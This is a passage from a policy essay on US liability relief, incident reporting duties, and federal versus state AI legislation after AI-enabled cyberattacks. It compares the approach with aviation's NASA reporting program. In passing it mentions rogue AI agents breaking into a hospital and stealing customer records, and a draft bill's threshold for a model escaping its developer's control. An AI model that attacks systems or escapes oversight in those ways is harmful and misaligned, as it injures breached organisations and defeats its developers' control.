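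Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports instead that the task force wants regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defenses AI has overwhelmed. The administration's own statement supports this account. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters story based on that statement, describes two separate subjects: Emil Michael's progress on standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and how to let critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

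The relief was therefore most likely meant for companies attacked with AI. Geller quotes reasoning about organizations that recently had "reasonable protections in place," which fits a hospital that an agent broke into much better than it fits the agent's developer. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed official, who could easily have used the word "companies" for both victims and developers. If the relief was meant for victims, Hugging Face might have qualified after the July attack, but OpenAI would not have. An AI developer could still qualify as a victim if, for example, hackers used AI to steal its weights.

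Whichever companies it covers, the recommendation only asks federal agencies to hold back. It doesn't bind state officials or stop private lawsuits, and California sued OpenAI four days later. Legal experts cited in *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) say victims of a rogue agent could sue the company that created it, the company that deployed it or the company that it breached.

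Only legislation can give companies firm legal protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that monitor their networks for threats and share what they find, but CNA reported that it was due to expire in December. If Congress lets it lapse, companies that share details of an attack could lose a legal defense while the White House is asking them to share more.

### Incentive or impunity

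Fear of liability discourages reporting. Gold Eagle is a federal program in which AI developers, security firms and infrastructure operators share newly discovered vulnerabilities. FDD (2026), a national security think tank, expects companies to hold back if what they share could expose them to lawsuits or antitrust claims. Developers have the same worry about incident reports, from which injured customers could learn exactly what to ask for in court.

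But forgiving companies for an incident is different from protecting them because they reported it. Suppose a bank leaves a known software flaw unfixed for a year, and an AI agent then uses it to steal customers' records. If regulators forgive the bank just because the attacker used AI, the bank gains nothing by telling them quickly, and other banks have less reason to fix their own software. None of the accounts of the November meeting says that a company would have to report an incident to get the relief. Without that condition, the relief would do more to compensate companies for bad luck than to encourage reporting.

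American aviation has a better model. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to a confidential NASA program within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, so the government gets reports it would not otherwise receive. The protection doesn't cover crimes, deliberate violations or accidents, which prevents reckless pilots from using the program to escape punishment.

A rule protecting AI developers that report incidents promptly and honestly would stop regulators from using those reports as evidence against them. Regulators could still act on evidence from other sources, such as the victim's records. A developer would remain liable for the damage, and it would lose the protection if it had first hidden the incident or ignored an earlier warning. Congress included part of this protection in a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which bars agencies from basing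 enforcement solely on a company's required report.

Such a legal shield would be more valuable to companies if liability became stricter. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to reasonably limit their models' hacking capabilities, according to Stanciuc. Under that standard, a prompt report might help a developer show it was careful. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. A report could then supply most of the evidence a victim needs, so a developer would have a stronger reason to delay it.

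### Federal bills and state laws

The House discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would both create federal reporting duties. Under the House draft, large frontier developers would report critical safety incidents to the NIST center. Under Anthropic's draft, reports of major safety incidents would go to the Commerce Department (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so both drafts would direct reports to the same department.

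Anthropic's plan would also require reports from outside evaluators, who would register with the department and regularly review each developer and its models. They would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. Officials would no longer depend entirely on what companies disclose about themselves, though evaluators could report only the risks they found.

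The policy framework behind the draft would cover a developer of very large models if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The budget test would include a well-funded startup with no product to sell, which the revenue test in the state laws does not cover.

The draft would also limit what the government can do with a report. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

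These limits would have helped Anthropic in June. The department would have had to show a judge that Fable 5 posed a danger on that scale, and the evidence Anthropic later described fell far short of that. This is a reason to read the draft as an interested party's proposal. But requiring officials to present their evidence to a judge would help any developer in the same position, including one the administration disliked.

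Both proposals would override state laws. The House draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Anthropic's proposal would displace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but Baker Botts does not say whether this would be permanent or temporary. The effect on companies would depend on whether the federal duty replaced all the state requirements it displaced. For example, a federal incident report could replace California's. But if Congress also ended the quarterly summaries of internal use, officials could lose their only regular source of information about unreleased models.

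The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws without new legislation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a unit to challenge them in court, and he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override conflicting state ones. The department's new task force has taken over that unit's staff and open cases, according to ExecutiveGov. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains binding unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

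Congress could avoid most of this conflict by setting a federal minimum and letting states require more. Companies would object that they might still face several sets of rules, and the objection is fair as it applies to forms and deadlines. A single federal form, with copies sent to the states, would address it without reducing the information officials receive.
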